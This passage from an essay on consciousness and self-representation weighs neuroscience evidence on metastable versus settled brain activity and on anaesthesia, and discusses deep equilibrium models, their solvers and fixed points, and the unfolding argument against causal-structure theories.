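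A defender of settled states can explain the flips by noise, or by the kind of habituation that ends a resonance in Grossberg's theory. On the rival view, brain activity slows down near certain patterns, stays there for a while and moves on without settling, and experience accompanies this passing activity. If that is right, O'Brien and Opie tied experience to settled states that the brain rarely or never reaches.

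### How activity can linger without settling

Scott Kelso and Emmanuelle Tognoli study groups of neurons that influence each other but have different natural rhythms. Let φ be the relative phase of two such groups, meaning how many degrees one is ahead of the other in its cycle. Left alone, the faster group would gain d degrees at each step. The coupling between the groups pulls it back by up to 10 degrees:

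φ(t+1) = φ(t) + d − 10 sin φ(t)

If d is 9.9, the phase settles at about 82 degrees, where the pull exactly cancels the gain. If d is 10.1, the pull can't cancel the gain anywhere, so there is no fixed point. But at 90 degrees the phase changes by only 0.1 degrees per step, compared with 20.1 degrees on the opposite side of the circle. A full lap takes about 250 steps, and the pair spends more than 200 of them within 30 degrees of the slowest point. The phase therefore stays near the former attractor for a long time and then moves away without any noise or outside push. This delay gets shorter as d increases, and when d is 12, a lap takes only about 54 steps.

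This is metastability in Kelso and Tognoli's sense. *Strange attractors* (2026) describes it as a balance in which brain regions keep some independence while joining temporary groups, and calls the stable states that have disappeared "remnants".

Chaotic itinerancy, which Ichiro Tsuda and Kunihiko Kaneko described, needs more units and follows a less regular route. Activity is drawn toward an ordered pattern from most directions, stays near it for a while, and escapes along one of the few directions that lead out. It then wanders chaotically until it reaches another such pattern, called an "attractor ruin". Small differences grow during the wandering, so the next ruin is hard to predict. In a 2001 article, Tsuda proposed that the brain uses this process to move among memories.

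Mikhail Rabinovich's version is more orderly. Suppose three groups of neurons inhibit one another as in rock, paper, scissors. Group A silences C but lets B grow, B silences A but lets C grow, and C silences B but lets A grow. In the usual model, a silent group stays silent, so "only A active" is a fixed point. But it is a saddle, because the slightest activity in B will grow. If B's activity doubles at each step, it takes about ten steps to reach full strength from a thousandth of that level, and about twenty from a millionth. So the closer the network gets to a saddle, the longer it stays there. Disturbances in other directions shrink, so the network visits the saddles in the same order each time.

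The first example no longer has any state with x = f(x). Rabinovich's network has three such states, but its activity only passes near them.

### Seen and unseen stimuli

The most useful experiments compare trials in which people see something with trials in which they miss it. Schurger (2010), in *Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations*, scanned 12 people while they looked at two-coloured line drawings of faces and houses. People saw the drawing when both eyes received the same colours. When the colours were swapped for one eye, the two versions fused and people saw only a yellowish square. For these invisible drawings, they guessed the category correctly 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and their bets did not reflect whether they were right. A program could still identify the category from activity in the temporal lobes, with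 58 per cent accuracy for invisible drawings and 63 per cent for visible ones.

A vector can represent the brain activity on each trial, with its length showing the strength of the activity and its direction showing the pattern. In the places that carried information about invisible drawings, the direction varied less from trial to trial when people could see the drawing, but the length did not differ. In the places most informative about visible drawings, the variation in direction did not differ either. Schurger suggests that conscious information might correspond to the "settled" states of recurrent networks, or that it might simply have a more discrete form.

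A pattern of brain activity can be reproducible without being settled, just as a recorded song is the same every time but keeps changing as it plays. Biyu He makes this distinction in *Robust, Transient Neural Dynamics during Conscious Perception* and adds the opposite case, in which activity settles on every trial but into a different pattern each time. The brain scans from the face and house experiment captured each trial at a single moment, about four seconds after the drawing appeared, so they can't show whether the activity had settled.

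Schurger, Sarigiannidis and Dehaene (2015), in *Cortical Activity is More Stable When Sensory Stimuli are Consciously Perceived*, used magnetic and electrical recordings, which are fast enough to follow a single trial. People looked at stimuli so faint that they saw only some of them. On seen trials, the pattern of activity was more similar across trials and, at about the same time, steadier within each trial. Steadiness alone was enough to classify individual trials as seen or unseen. In patients with disorders of consciousness who were listening to sounds, the same measure varied with their diagnosed level of consciousness. This is the best evidence for a link between experience and settled activity, although Schurger and colleagues describe a "transient stabilization".

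Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017) found nearly the opposite in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*. They showed 11 people a very faint striped patch for 33 to 67 milliseconds. People reported seeing it about half the time. When they did, they identified its tilt correctly on 97 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent when they said they had seen nothing.

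The experimenters recorded from 273 magnetic sensors, kept only the signal below 5 cycles per second, and measured how fast the overall pattern changed. This speed is the closest measure in the data to the residual, since both track how far the state moves in one step. On seen trials the speed rose sharply, peaked about 400 milliseconds after the patch appeared, and returned to normal after about a second. On unseen trials it rose much less. Seen and unseen activity differed most at around 500 milliseconds, when the seen activity was still changing fast. If seeing the patch consisted of the activity settling, we would expect the largest difference after the activity had come to rest.

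A more settled period followed. Baria and colleagues trained a program to tell seen from unseen trials using brain activity at one moment, then tested it on other moments. For activity between 200 milliseconds and a little over a second after the patch, the program worked well only close to the moment it was trained on. For later activity, it worked over a wide range of times, as it would if the pattern had stopped changing. But people had to wait several seconds before answering, so this late pattern may reflect their memory of the judgment rather than seeing the patch.

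Activity from different trials also converged on a similar path as it moved, which He compares to a chain of saddles. The region of possible states that the trials occupied shrank by 48 per cent after people saw the patch and answered correctly, but by only 18 per cent when they answered correctly without seeing it. The path depended partly on where the activity started. The program could use activity from up to 1.8 seconds before the patch appeared to predict, better than chance, whether someone would see it. This looks like two basins of attraction, each leading to a path instead of a resting point.

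Both experiments may be right because, unlike the slow activity, activity between 5 and 30 cycles per second became steadier on seen trials, from about 250 milliseconds to 1.25 seconds. Fast signals contribute most to moment-to-moment changes, so a measure of the whole signal's steadiness mainly reflects them. Decoding a pattern relies more on the slow signals. This would also explain why Moti Salti's group, which decoded the location of a stimulus in 2015, found activity less stable on seen trials.

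Baria and colleagues consider the slow activity more important because their program could classify individual trials from it with up to 80 per cent accuracy, but performed close to chance on the fast activity. I don't think this settles the matter, because the program used the pattern at only one moment and could easily miss differences in steadiness over time. The 2015 experiment measured steadiness directly and could classify trials by it.

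The response may also have been brief simply because the patch lasted at most a fifteenth of a second. In *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy who saw pictures for various lengths of time. In sensory areas, the pattern that distinguished one picture from another stayed stable, although the strength of the activity changed greatly. In frontal and parietal areas, information about the picture appeared only briefly at the start.

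The sensory result shows that a state can keep its content without being at a fixed point. If three neurons fire 8, 4 and 2 spikes and later fire 4, 2 and 1, each count has halved but the ratios are the same. A consumer that responds only to the ratios would treat the two states alike.

### Stability under anaesthesia

If experience depends on stable activity, we might expect anaesthesia to make the brain less stable. Two research groups have tested this and reported opposite results.

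Solovey, Alonso and colleagues (2015), in *Loss of consciousness is associated with stabilization of cortical activity*, recorded from grids of electrodes on the surface of monkeys' brains and fitted a model in which the next state is a matrix times the present one, plus noise. In awake monkeys, many of the matrix's eigenvalues were close to 1 in size, the edge of instability, where disturbances fade slowly. Under anaesthesia, the activity became more stable. Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, had already found the same in people given propofol, a common anaesthetic. *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics* (2019) used the effect to distinguish awake monkeys from those anaesthetised with several drugs. On this view, the waking brain stays close to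 instability because a small input can then have a large and lasting effect, while an anaesthetised brain is too stable to respond.

In *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex*, Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues recorded from about 250 electrodes inside the cortex of two monkeys. Their model predicts the next state from the present state and a stretch of past activity. Under propofol, disturbances took nearly twice as long to fade. The monkeys also heard a tone and felt a puff of air one second after the tone began. When they were awake, their brain activity returned to its baseline before the puff, but when they were unconscious, it was still recovering from the tone when the puff arrived.

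Both groups define stability by how quickly a disturbance dies away, but they estimate it differently. Eisen and colleagues fitted the one-step model to their own recordings, using half a second of data at a time as in earlier work. It predicted the next millisecond less accurately than assuming nothing would change. In simulated networks whose true stability they knew, their own estimates correlated with the true values at 0.993, compared with 0.714 for the one-step model's estimates.

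A small example shows why past activity matters. Suppose a signal follows the rule

x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) − 0.98x(t−1)

The signal x(t) swings back and forth every six steps, and the swings shrink by about 1 per cent per step. The best rule for predicting it from x(t) alone is roughly x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). From this rule we would conclude that half of any disturbance disappears at every step, which greatly overstates the system's stability. The error arises because one value of x doesn't show which way the signal is moving.

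However, this mistake probably doesn't explain the earlier findings. When the swings are slow enough, the one-step rule errs in the other direction and makes the system look less stable than it is. Propofol slows the brain's waves, so the error should have made the anaesthetised brain look unstable. The studies also used different electrodes and recording lengths, and half a second is too short to contain a whole slow wave. The best test would apply both methods to both sets of recordings. For now I would give more weight to Eisen's result, because its method did better on networks with a known answer and because the slow recovery from the tone is visible without a model.

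Some findings suggest that each group is partly right. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review from August 2026, reports that brain connectivity in volunteers showed "critical slowing", the sluggish recovery expected near a tipping point, before it declined sharply under propofol. This fits Eisen's account. In rats, though, electrical pulses produced fewer distinct patterns of activity under anaesthesia, which fits the idea of an unresponsive brain. The two findings are compatible, since a response can be both slow to fade and less varied. In *Neural activity patterns stabilize during wakefulness and conscious experience*, van Gaal (2025) reports that work on flies that were awake, asleep or anaesthetised also favours a link between waking and stability.

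Eisen's group later found the same destabilization with ketamine and dexmedetomidine, which act on different receptors from propofol (*Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics*). In *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, Trafton quotes Earl Miller, one of the researchers, as saying that the measure can't be used to tell which drug an animal received. This is promising for monitoring patients but complicates using destabilization as evidence about experience, because people on ketamine often have dream-like or out-of-body experiences while they appear unconscious (*Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, 2020). Unless the monkeys' doses were high enough to stop such experiences too, the destabilization may accompany unresponsiveness rather than a lack of experience.

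*Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states* (2025) reports that, in 15 people given xenon, the number of unstable modes generally followed the level of consciousness more closely than the concentration of the gas. This number is therefore at least not just a measure of how much drug is in the body.

None of these results shows that waking activity sits at a fixed point. A cyclist who recovers quickly from a bump is stable but still moving. Eisen and colleagues likewise describe normal brain activity as something that keeps changing and returns to its course after a disturbance. Activity in their awake monkeys could therefore be stable in this sense and still be fast-moving, like the activity Baria found in people.

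### Sustained activity or brief ignition

Two well-known theories make different predictions about how the brain sustains an experience. According to Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, something becomes conscious when a late burst of activity, called ignition, amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain, especially through the prefrontal cortex. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Its measure of this ability, phi, is zero if one can divide the network into independent parts without losing anything.

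Suppose a face stays on a screen for 1.5 seconds. The workspace theory predicts an ignition of about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds when the face appears and another when it disappears. Between the two ignitions, the brain would hold the information without sustained activity, as in activity-silent accounts of working memory. Integrated information theory predicts that the back of the cortex stays active for as long as the person sees the face.

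Supporters of both theories agreed on these predictions, and on what would count as failure, before a neutral group, the Cogitate consortium, tested them. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results from 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The experimenters measured brain activity with brain scans, magnetic recordings and, in patients, electrodes inside the brain.

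| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the stimulus | Found |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronized | Not found |
| Global workspace | Prefrontal activity carries what the person sees | Found for categories such as face or object, but mostly not for which way a face was turned |
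| Global workspace | Prefrontal ignition occurs again when the stimulus disappears | Generally not found |
| Global workspace | Prefrontal and visual areas synchronize | Found between frontal and early visual areas |

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that weak measurements can't explain the missing ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the stimulus appeared and other areas responded when it disappeared. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

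At the back of the brain, a program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy for about as long as the stimulus lasted, and a program trained at one moment also worked at others. In the prefrontal cortex, accuracy reached about 70 per cent, and training at one moment carried over for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Information about what a person sees is therefore fairly steady at the back of the brain and short-lived in the prefrontal cortex. These results fit those from Vishne's patients.

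But the picture was on the screen the whole time, and a chain of neurons with no feedback would also produce a steady output from a steady input. Lasting synchrony among the areas at the back of the brain would have been better evidence that they were keeping one another active, but the experimenters failed to find it.

### Experience in an unchanging network

Integrated information theory predicts sustained activity in the cortex, but it doesn't require activity or change for experience. Two neurons that each copy the other's last state, either 0 or 1, will stay at 0 if both start there. But if the first had been at 1, the second would have gone to 1 at the next step. Each neuron's state therefore limits the other's possible previous and next states, and cutting the connections would remove these limits. According to the theory, this gives the pair some integrated information, and so a very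 simple experience.

Now suppose an experimenter clamps both neurons at 0, so that neither can respond to the other. Their activity doesn't change, but phi falls to zero. The theory thus distinguishes silent neurons from neurons that can't fire, because phi depends on what the network would do in other states as well as on what it is doing.

Tononi has argued, with some merit, that a conscious network needn't be doing anything interesting. He uses the example of people staring at a blank wall, who still experience a surface that extends in every direction even though very little seems to change.

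Tononi was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, even if it never computed anything useful. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which most people find hard to believe. This is the liberality objection again, applied to a system that can be enormous and inactive instead of tiny.

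The clamped neurons suggest a further objection. Two brains could have exactly the same activity for a whole minute, and the theory could imply that only one of them had any experience, because they would have behaved differently in circumstances that never arose. A defender can reply that a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This is true, but an experience seems to be something that happens during the minute, whereas fragility is a standing property of the glass.

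Settling makes no difference to the integrated information of the pair of neurons. If one starts at 1 and the other at 0, they swap values forever and never reach a fixed point, but they have as much integrated information as when they rest. The clamped pair is at a fixed point, since it satisfies x = f(x), but it has no integrated information. Under integrated information theory, a conscious network also influences itself, which is a claim about causes. Showing that the network represents itself would take a further argument.

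### Near-fixed and repeating states

If experience accompanies passing activity, then conscious states don't satisfy x = f(x), and an account of self-representation that requires exact fixed points fails for brains. Same-order theories would survive, because the representation and integration that Kriegel's two-part account requires could both occur in a pattern that was already changing into the next one. Someone who wants to keep fixed points in the account has to loosen the requirement that they be exact.

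We could count a state as settled if its residual, the amount it changes in one step, is small. The two groups of neurons with different rhythms never stop drifting, but they change two hundred times more slowly near 90 degrees than on the far side of the circle. However, the residual depends on the length of a step, and every brain state barely changes over a microsecond. We could instead compare the network's speed with its usual speed. The fast activity on seen trials would then count as nearly settled, because it slowed down when people saw the patch, and the slow activity would not, because it sped up. Or we could ask whether the state lasts long enough for some consumer to read it, but then whether a state represents itself would depend on how quickly something else can respond.

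The other way is to accept states that come back. The relative phase returns after every lap, so each point is a fixed point of the rule that advances the system by one full lap, as in any limit cycle. (Some language models that reuse the same layers also fall into repeating orbits.) In binocular rivalry, the face returns after the house, but at irregular intervals and presumably not with exactly the same activity. The paths that Baria found are reproducible in a weaker sense, since a similar path occurs when the person sees the patch again on another trial. But being repeatable doesn't make a path represent itself, just as being replayable doesn't make the recorded song about itself.

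If we read a state that only nearly maps to itself as a record of the previous state, the record can be inaccurate. For example, a phase of 90.1 degrees might follow one of 90. But nothing in the pair of rhythms uses the record, so the error has no consequences.

People in rivalry experiments may come closer to self-representation. They can press a button when the face they see starts to change into the house. The picture of the face isn't fading, and they often know this, so they are reporting a change in their own experience. Some part of the brain must register that the current state is being replaced, and it could be wrong, as when someone presses the button too early. This would support a same-order reading if the signal is part of the visual state, and a higher-order reading if it is separate. In both cases, the brain produces the signal while the state is changing, so the signal doesn't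 depend on the state being a fixed point.

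## Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) by definition computes its output from a fixed point, whereas it is hard to show that a brain ever reaches one. An ordinary deep network passes its input x through a stack of layers. A DEQ instead solves the equation z = f(z, x) for a state z, and a final step computes the output from z.

In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) started from networks that apply the same layer many times. They noticed that each pass tended to change the activity less than the one before, and reasoned that a program could look for the end point directly. The input goes into every pass because, if it were supplied only in the starting state, it would have no effect on an end point that didn't depend on that state.

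### Solving for the state

Take a single unit whose activity z divides its own input:

z = x/(1 + z)

If x is 2, then z = 1 is a fixed point, since 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The simplest way to find it is to start at 0 and keep applying the rule. As *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) points out, K passes through an f with L layers are equivalent to one pass through an ordinary network K × L layers deep that reuses the same weights.

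Faster methods look for the state z at which the residual, f(z, x) − z, is zero. Broyden's method, which Bai and his co-authors used, estimates from earlier steps how the residual responds to changes in z, then moves to where it should be zero. Anderson acceleration mixes several recent states so that their residuals nearly cancel. According to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025), Anderson acceleration has become popular because it takes less computation and works better. For a single unit, both methods amount to drawing a straight line through the last two residuals and moving to where the line crosses zero.

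| Step | Plain iteration | Broyden's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.909 | 1.0007 |

This unit is simple enough to need no search at all. The formula z = (−1 + √(1 + 4x))/2 gives 1 immediately.

### Training through a fixed point

To train a network, one needs to know how its output changes when a weight or an input changes. The usual method stores the activity of every layer and works backwards through them. A DEQ can skip this by differentiating both sides of z = f(z, x). Write f_x for the slope of f when only x changes, and f_z for its slope when only z changes. Then

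dz/dx = f_x + f_z × dz/dx, so dz/dx = f_x / (1 − f_z)

In the example, f_x = 1/(1 + z) = 0.5 and f_z = −x/(1 + z)² = −0.5, so dz/dx = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Raising x from 2 to 2.3 should therefore raise z by about 0.1, and the new fixed point is 1.097. The same formula works for a weight in place of x. With many units, 1 − f_z becomes a matrix, and the division becomes solving a set of linear equations.

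This method, called implicit differentiation, needs only the final state. In a test on Wikipedia text, Bai and colleagues compared a 70-layer network with a DEQ version of it. The DEQ used 3.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 24.7 and predicted words about equally well, but it took 2.4 times as long to train and 1.6 times as long to run.

A common shortcut leaves out the division and uses f_x alone. Here that gives 0.5 instead of 0.333, which has the right sign but is too large. Adding terms of the series 1/(1 − f_z) = 1 + f_z + f_z² + …, which converges if |f_z| < 1, can improve the estimate. However, *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) proves that adding terms can make training end with worse weights, even in a linear model with one unit.

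### No solution, or too many

If f always brings two states closer together by at least some fixed factor, there is exactly one fixed point and plain iteration finds it from any start. Without a condition of this kind, there may be several fixed points or none, and plain iteration may fail to find one that exists. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, use the rule z = max(0, az + b) to show this. With a = 2 and b = −1, both 0 and 1 are fixed points. With a = 2 and b = 1, there are none. With a = −2 and b = 3, the only fixed point is 1, but plain iteration from 0 alternates between 0 and 3 forever. Broyden's method reaches 1 in four steps.

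The dividing unit has a second fixed point at −2, since 2/(1 − 2) = −2. The slope there is −2, so small disturbances grow. Plain iteration from −1.9 moves away and eventually settles at 1. Newton's method, which Broyden's method approximates, goes from −1.9 to −1.993 and then to −2. A DEQ can therefore return a fixed point that is not an attractor and that plain iteration would almost never reach.

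Bai and colleagues found that their solver needed more steps as training went on. Some later designs, such as the one in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020), restrict the network so that a solution always exists. Sato (2026) used such a restriction in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* to make an image classifier up to 4.75 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

A solver can also find a fixed point that does nothing useful. Singh (2026), in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, trained a DEQ to decide whether one node in a directed graph could be reached from another. The solved state matched the starting state to within about a millionth. When Singh skipped the solver and used the starting state instead, accuracy changed by 0.00 percentage points in all 18 runs. Starting from random noise during training didn't help, because the solver then returned the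 noise and the next stage learned to ignore it. The function f had come to return any state almost unchanged, so these states satisfied z = f(z, x) almost perfectly but contributed nothing to the answer.

### Attractor Models

In May 2026, *Solve the Loop* applied the approach to language models with up to 770 million parameters. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) had already reported that language models that loop through the same layers often settle into a repeating cycle. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad solved for the end state instead of running a set number of loops.

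A DEQ usually starts its search from zero. An Attractor Model starts from a guess made by an ordinary transformer, called the backbone. The guess is a vector that could already be translated into a next-word prediction. A smaller module then refines this vector, using Anderson acceleration, until the residual is small or the steps run out. The module receives the original guess at every step. In a test version that received it only at the start, 12.4 per cent of the words settled before the steps ran out, compared with 99.7 per cent in the standard design.

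The largest Attractor Model had a perplexity of 15.21 on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty, and lower is better. A standard transformer of the same nominal size scored 22.37, and one with 1.3 billion parameters scored 17.26 after training on twice as much text. On ordinary held-out text, the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer was slightly better, at 11.95 against 12.09. The gains may not all come from the equilibrium, because the listed settings give the Attractor Model 37 layers and the transformer of the same size 18.

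Results on puzzles were also mixed. An Attractor Model with 27 million parameters, trained on about a thousand examples, solved 91.4 per cent of a set of hard Sudokus and 93.1 per cent of a set of hard mazes. With 7 million parameters, it solved 54.3 and 46.7 per cent. The best competing model, a tiny network that repeats its update a fixed number of times, solved 74.7 and 85.3 per cent with 7 million parameters but no puzzles with 27 million.

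The most interesting result for self-representation is what Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call equilibrium internalization. As the language models trained, the backbone's first guess moved closer to the fixed point. After training, they could remove the solver and read the prediction directly from this guess with little loss. The backbone has no loop, so a feedforward network had learned to produce roughly the state the solver would have found.

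Singh's results suggest another explanation, that the solver never had any effect. But the backbone alone beat larger transformers trained without a solver, which suggests that the solver helped during training, although the extra layers again make the comparison less reliable.

### Different starts, same answer

Singh's solver returned whatever state it started from. At the other extreme is a network that reaches the same state from every start. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call this path independence in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. The rule z → (z + 1)/2 is path independent because repeating it leads to 1 from any starting value, while z → z + 1 is not. To measure path independence in a network, they solve for two inputs, restart each search from the other input's solution, and compare the new states with the old ones. A score of 1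 means each new state points in the same direction as the old one.

The researchers trained networks on 9-by-9 mazes and tested them on larger ones. On 13-by-13 mazes, a network with a path-independence score of 1.00 solved every maze, and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87 per cent. They then searched for starting states that would mislead the networks. These states reduced the lower-scoring network's accuracy to zero but did not affect the other network's. In another task, training from random starting states made networks more path independent and better at harder problems, so path independence probably helped cause the improvement in that task.

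The link between path independence and performance on longer sequences may not hold everywhere. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to multiply long sequences of symbols, and path-independence scores did not predict which models would work on longer sequences. They also prove that once a network has reached a fixed point, skipping further loops changes nothing, so this test cannot show how the network got there.

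One of the maze-solving networks of Anil and colleagues never reached a fixed point. Plain iteration led it into one cycle of states and Broyden's method into another, yet its accuracy was 99.98 per cent with plain iteration and 99.97 per cent with Broyden's method. The step that reads out the answer must have ignored the differences between these states. The states all encoded the path through the maze, which they could do without satisfying z = f(z, x).

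### Feedforward networks as fixed points

Even a network with no loops has a fixed point if one treats all its layers as a single state. Suppose the first layer doubles the input x and the second adds 1 to the first layer's activity. If a and b are the activities of the two layers, the rule for updating both at once is

(a, b) → (2x, a + 1)

With x = 2, the state (0, 0) becomes (4, 1), then (4, 5), and then stops changing. Any disturbance disappears within two steps, so (4, 5) is also an attractor, and its basin includes every state. Bai and colleagues use this construction to turn any deep network into one that repeats a single rule. El Ghaoui and colleagues show that a network without loops always has exactly one fixed point.

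The liberality objection is therefore stronger than the thermostat and pendulum examples suggested. With a steady input, every feedforward network satisfies x = f(x), including those used as the standard example of a system without recurrence. The state also doesn't have to be the resting state of anything that changes over time. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) build controllers that solve a fixed-point equation from scratch for each measurement and carry nothing over from the last one.

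A defender might reply that only fixed points of real loops count. The equation would then no longer be the criterion, and the defender would need a reason to think loops matter.

### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues that no experiment could provide such a reason, at least for consciousness. It targets theories that identify consciousness with a pattern of causal connections, such as Lamme's recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. The argument relies on the fact that a feedforward network can replace a loop and behave identically in any experiment, as in the three-sensor thermostat example. Looking inside the two networks wouldn't settle which is conscious, because experiments on consciousness rely on physical measurements that researchers ultimately check against people's reports. Researchers can't assume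 in advance that a certain kind of internal activity indicates consciousness, since that is what they are trying to find out.

Suppose a surgeon replaces the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says that they hear the rain and enjoy it. If they do hear it, loops aren't necessary for hearing. If defenders of a theory that requires loops insist that the person doesn't hear it, no report could ever count against the theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or scientifically untestable. Conversely, one can add a loop with as much integrated information as one likes and then cancel its effect on the output.

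Supporters of integrated information theory accept that such replacements are possible, but hold that the two networks would differ in consciousness despite behaving alike. They see this as a reason to pay more attention to subjective experience itself. Doerig and colleagues call this circular, because the theory itself is the only reason to think that the feedforward network is unconscious.

A better reply for a defender of causal structure is that researchers needn't assume loops matter. They could start with ordinary people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and find out which internal differences go with seeing and not seeing. If loops explained those differences better than anything else, researchers could reasonably apply the result to unfamiliar systems, even ones that behave identically, since scientists often extend theories beyond the cases they can check. But in human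 brains, loops and the functions they perform occur together. The evidence from people may therefore fit "loops matter" and "what the loops do matters" equally well, even though the two views imply different conclusions about the implant.

The argument doesn't apply to theories that define consciousness by function. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version of the global workspace, in which each layer copies its contents to the next so that other processes can read them at any time. Whether the argument applies to Kriegel's two-part account depends on what he means by integration. The units of an equilibrium constrain one another, but a feedforward network could compute the same values separately. If integration requires this mutual influence, his theory faces the same dilemma as Lamme's. If it requires only that the two parts work together in guiding thought and action, a feedforward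 network could achieve it without a fixed point.

### A state that the rule never updates again

Once a DEQ has found its state, the program reads the answer from it and may never apply f to it again. The equation z = f(z, x) then describes only what f would return if the program did apply it. The square-root formula gives 1 for an input of 2 whether or not anyone has thought of the dividing rule, and 1 is also a fixed point of squaring, taking a reciprocal and many other rules. If mapping to itself made the state represent itself, it would be unclear which of these rules counted when none was running.

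A defender could choose the rule that the solver actually used. But in an Attractor Model, the solver's result and the backbone's guess can be nearly the same vector, and the model turns both into words in the same way. Both vectors get their content from training on next words, so they are about the next word and are wrong when a different word follows.

The training program does use the fact that a state is a fixed point, because the formula f_x/(1 − f_z) is exact only at a fixed point. If the solver for the dividing unit stopped early, at 0.667, the formula would give 0.349 instead of 0.333, and training would adjust the weights by slightly the wrong amount. The program treats each state it receives as settled even when it isn't, for instance because the solver ran out of steps.

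This is an error about the state's own condition, but the state doesn't contain the mistaken information. The program relies on the solver having stopped, much as someone making tea relies on the click of a kettle. The click indicates that the water has boiled, but the water doesn't represent its own boiling. In a DEQ that stops when the residual is small, the corresponding signal is in the solver, outside the state z.

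## Settling time and learned halting

A network that measured its own progress and used the measurement would more plausibly represent something about itself than a deep equilibrium model, in which the solver does both. Engineers have built several such networks to save computation, and people seem to do something similar when they judge how sure they are of a decision.

### What a small residual means

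Suppose a number approaches its fixed point, and each step multiplies its distance from that point by λ. If the distance is d, it will be λd after the next step, so the step covers (1 − λ)d. The residual is the size of this step. Therefore

distance = residual / (1 − λ)

A residual of 0.01 means a distance of 0.1 from the fixed point if λ is 0.9, but a distance of 1.0 if λ is 0.99. A small residual may therefore mean that the state is close to the fixed point, or only that it is approaching slowly. To tell these cases apart, a system needs information about its own rate of settling.

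It could estimate the rate from two residuals in a row. If they are 0.01 and 0.0099, λ is 0.99 and the distance was 1.0. But this works only if everything settles at the same rate. Suppose the number is the sum of two parts, each of which starts at a distance of 1 from rest. One part halves its distance at every step, and the other reduces it by 1 per cent. The first two residuals are 0.51 and 0.26. Because they come almost entirely from the fast part, they give an estimated starting distance of about 1.04, when the true distance is 2.

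Oscillation has the opposite effect. If λ is −0.99, the number jumps from one side of its fixed point to the other, and each jump is almost twice as long as the number's distance from that point before the jump. When the number is only 0.1 away, it still moves by 0.199.

An outside observer can calculate all this, as with the energy of a Hopfield network, but the system can use the result only if some part of the system does the calculation.

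### Decision time and confidence

The time a decision takes is a cruder measure of progress, and people appear to use it. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, showed six observers flickering dots, at most 51 per cent of which moved together, either up or down. When ready, observers made a single eye movement to one of two bars, choosing the bar to report the direction and the point along it to report their confidence.

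Observers were more confident when the motion was stronger. For motion of a given strength, they were less confident after slower decisions, including mistaken ones. Five of the six were more confident in their mistakes when the motion was strong than when it was weak. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* reports the same for three of four people. This is a problem for accounts on which confidence depends only on how far the evidence is from the dividing line between "up" and "down". On these accounts, strong upward motion should rarely leave the evidence on the "down" side, and then only just past the line, so people should be least confident in those mistakes.

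Hard decisions are slower and less accurate, so Kiani and colleagues needed a way to change decision time alone. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they replayed the previous 160 milliseconds of the display backwards, which roughly cancelled the evidence it had provided. None of the five people in this experiment noticed. Their decisions took 223 milliseconds longer on average and were about as accurate as before, but four of the five became measurably less confident, by about as much as expected from the extra time. Kiani and colleagues suggest that the brain uses time as a proxy for difficulty.

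In their model, evidence for "up" and "down" builds up separately until one total reaches a limit. Confidence depends on both how long this takes and how close the losing total comes to the limit. The model stops at a limit rather than settling into a fixed point, but attractor networks can produce similar behaviour. In *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, an attractor network reproduced the relationship between each participant's accuracy, response time and confidence when they judged the orientation of a pattern. It also reproduced people's tendency to respond faster after a confident trial, without any special feedback from the previous decision.

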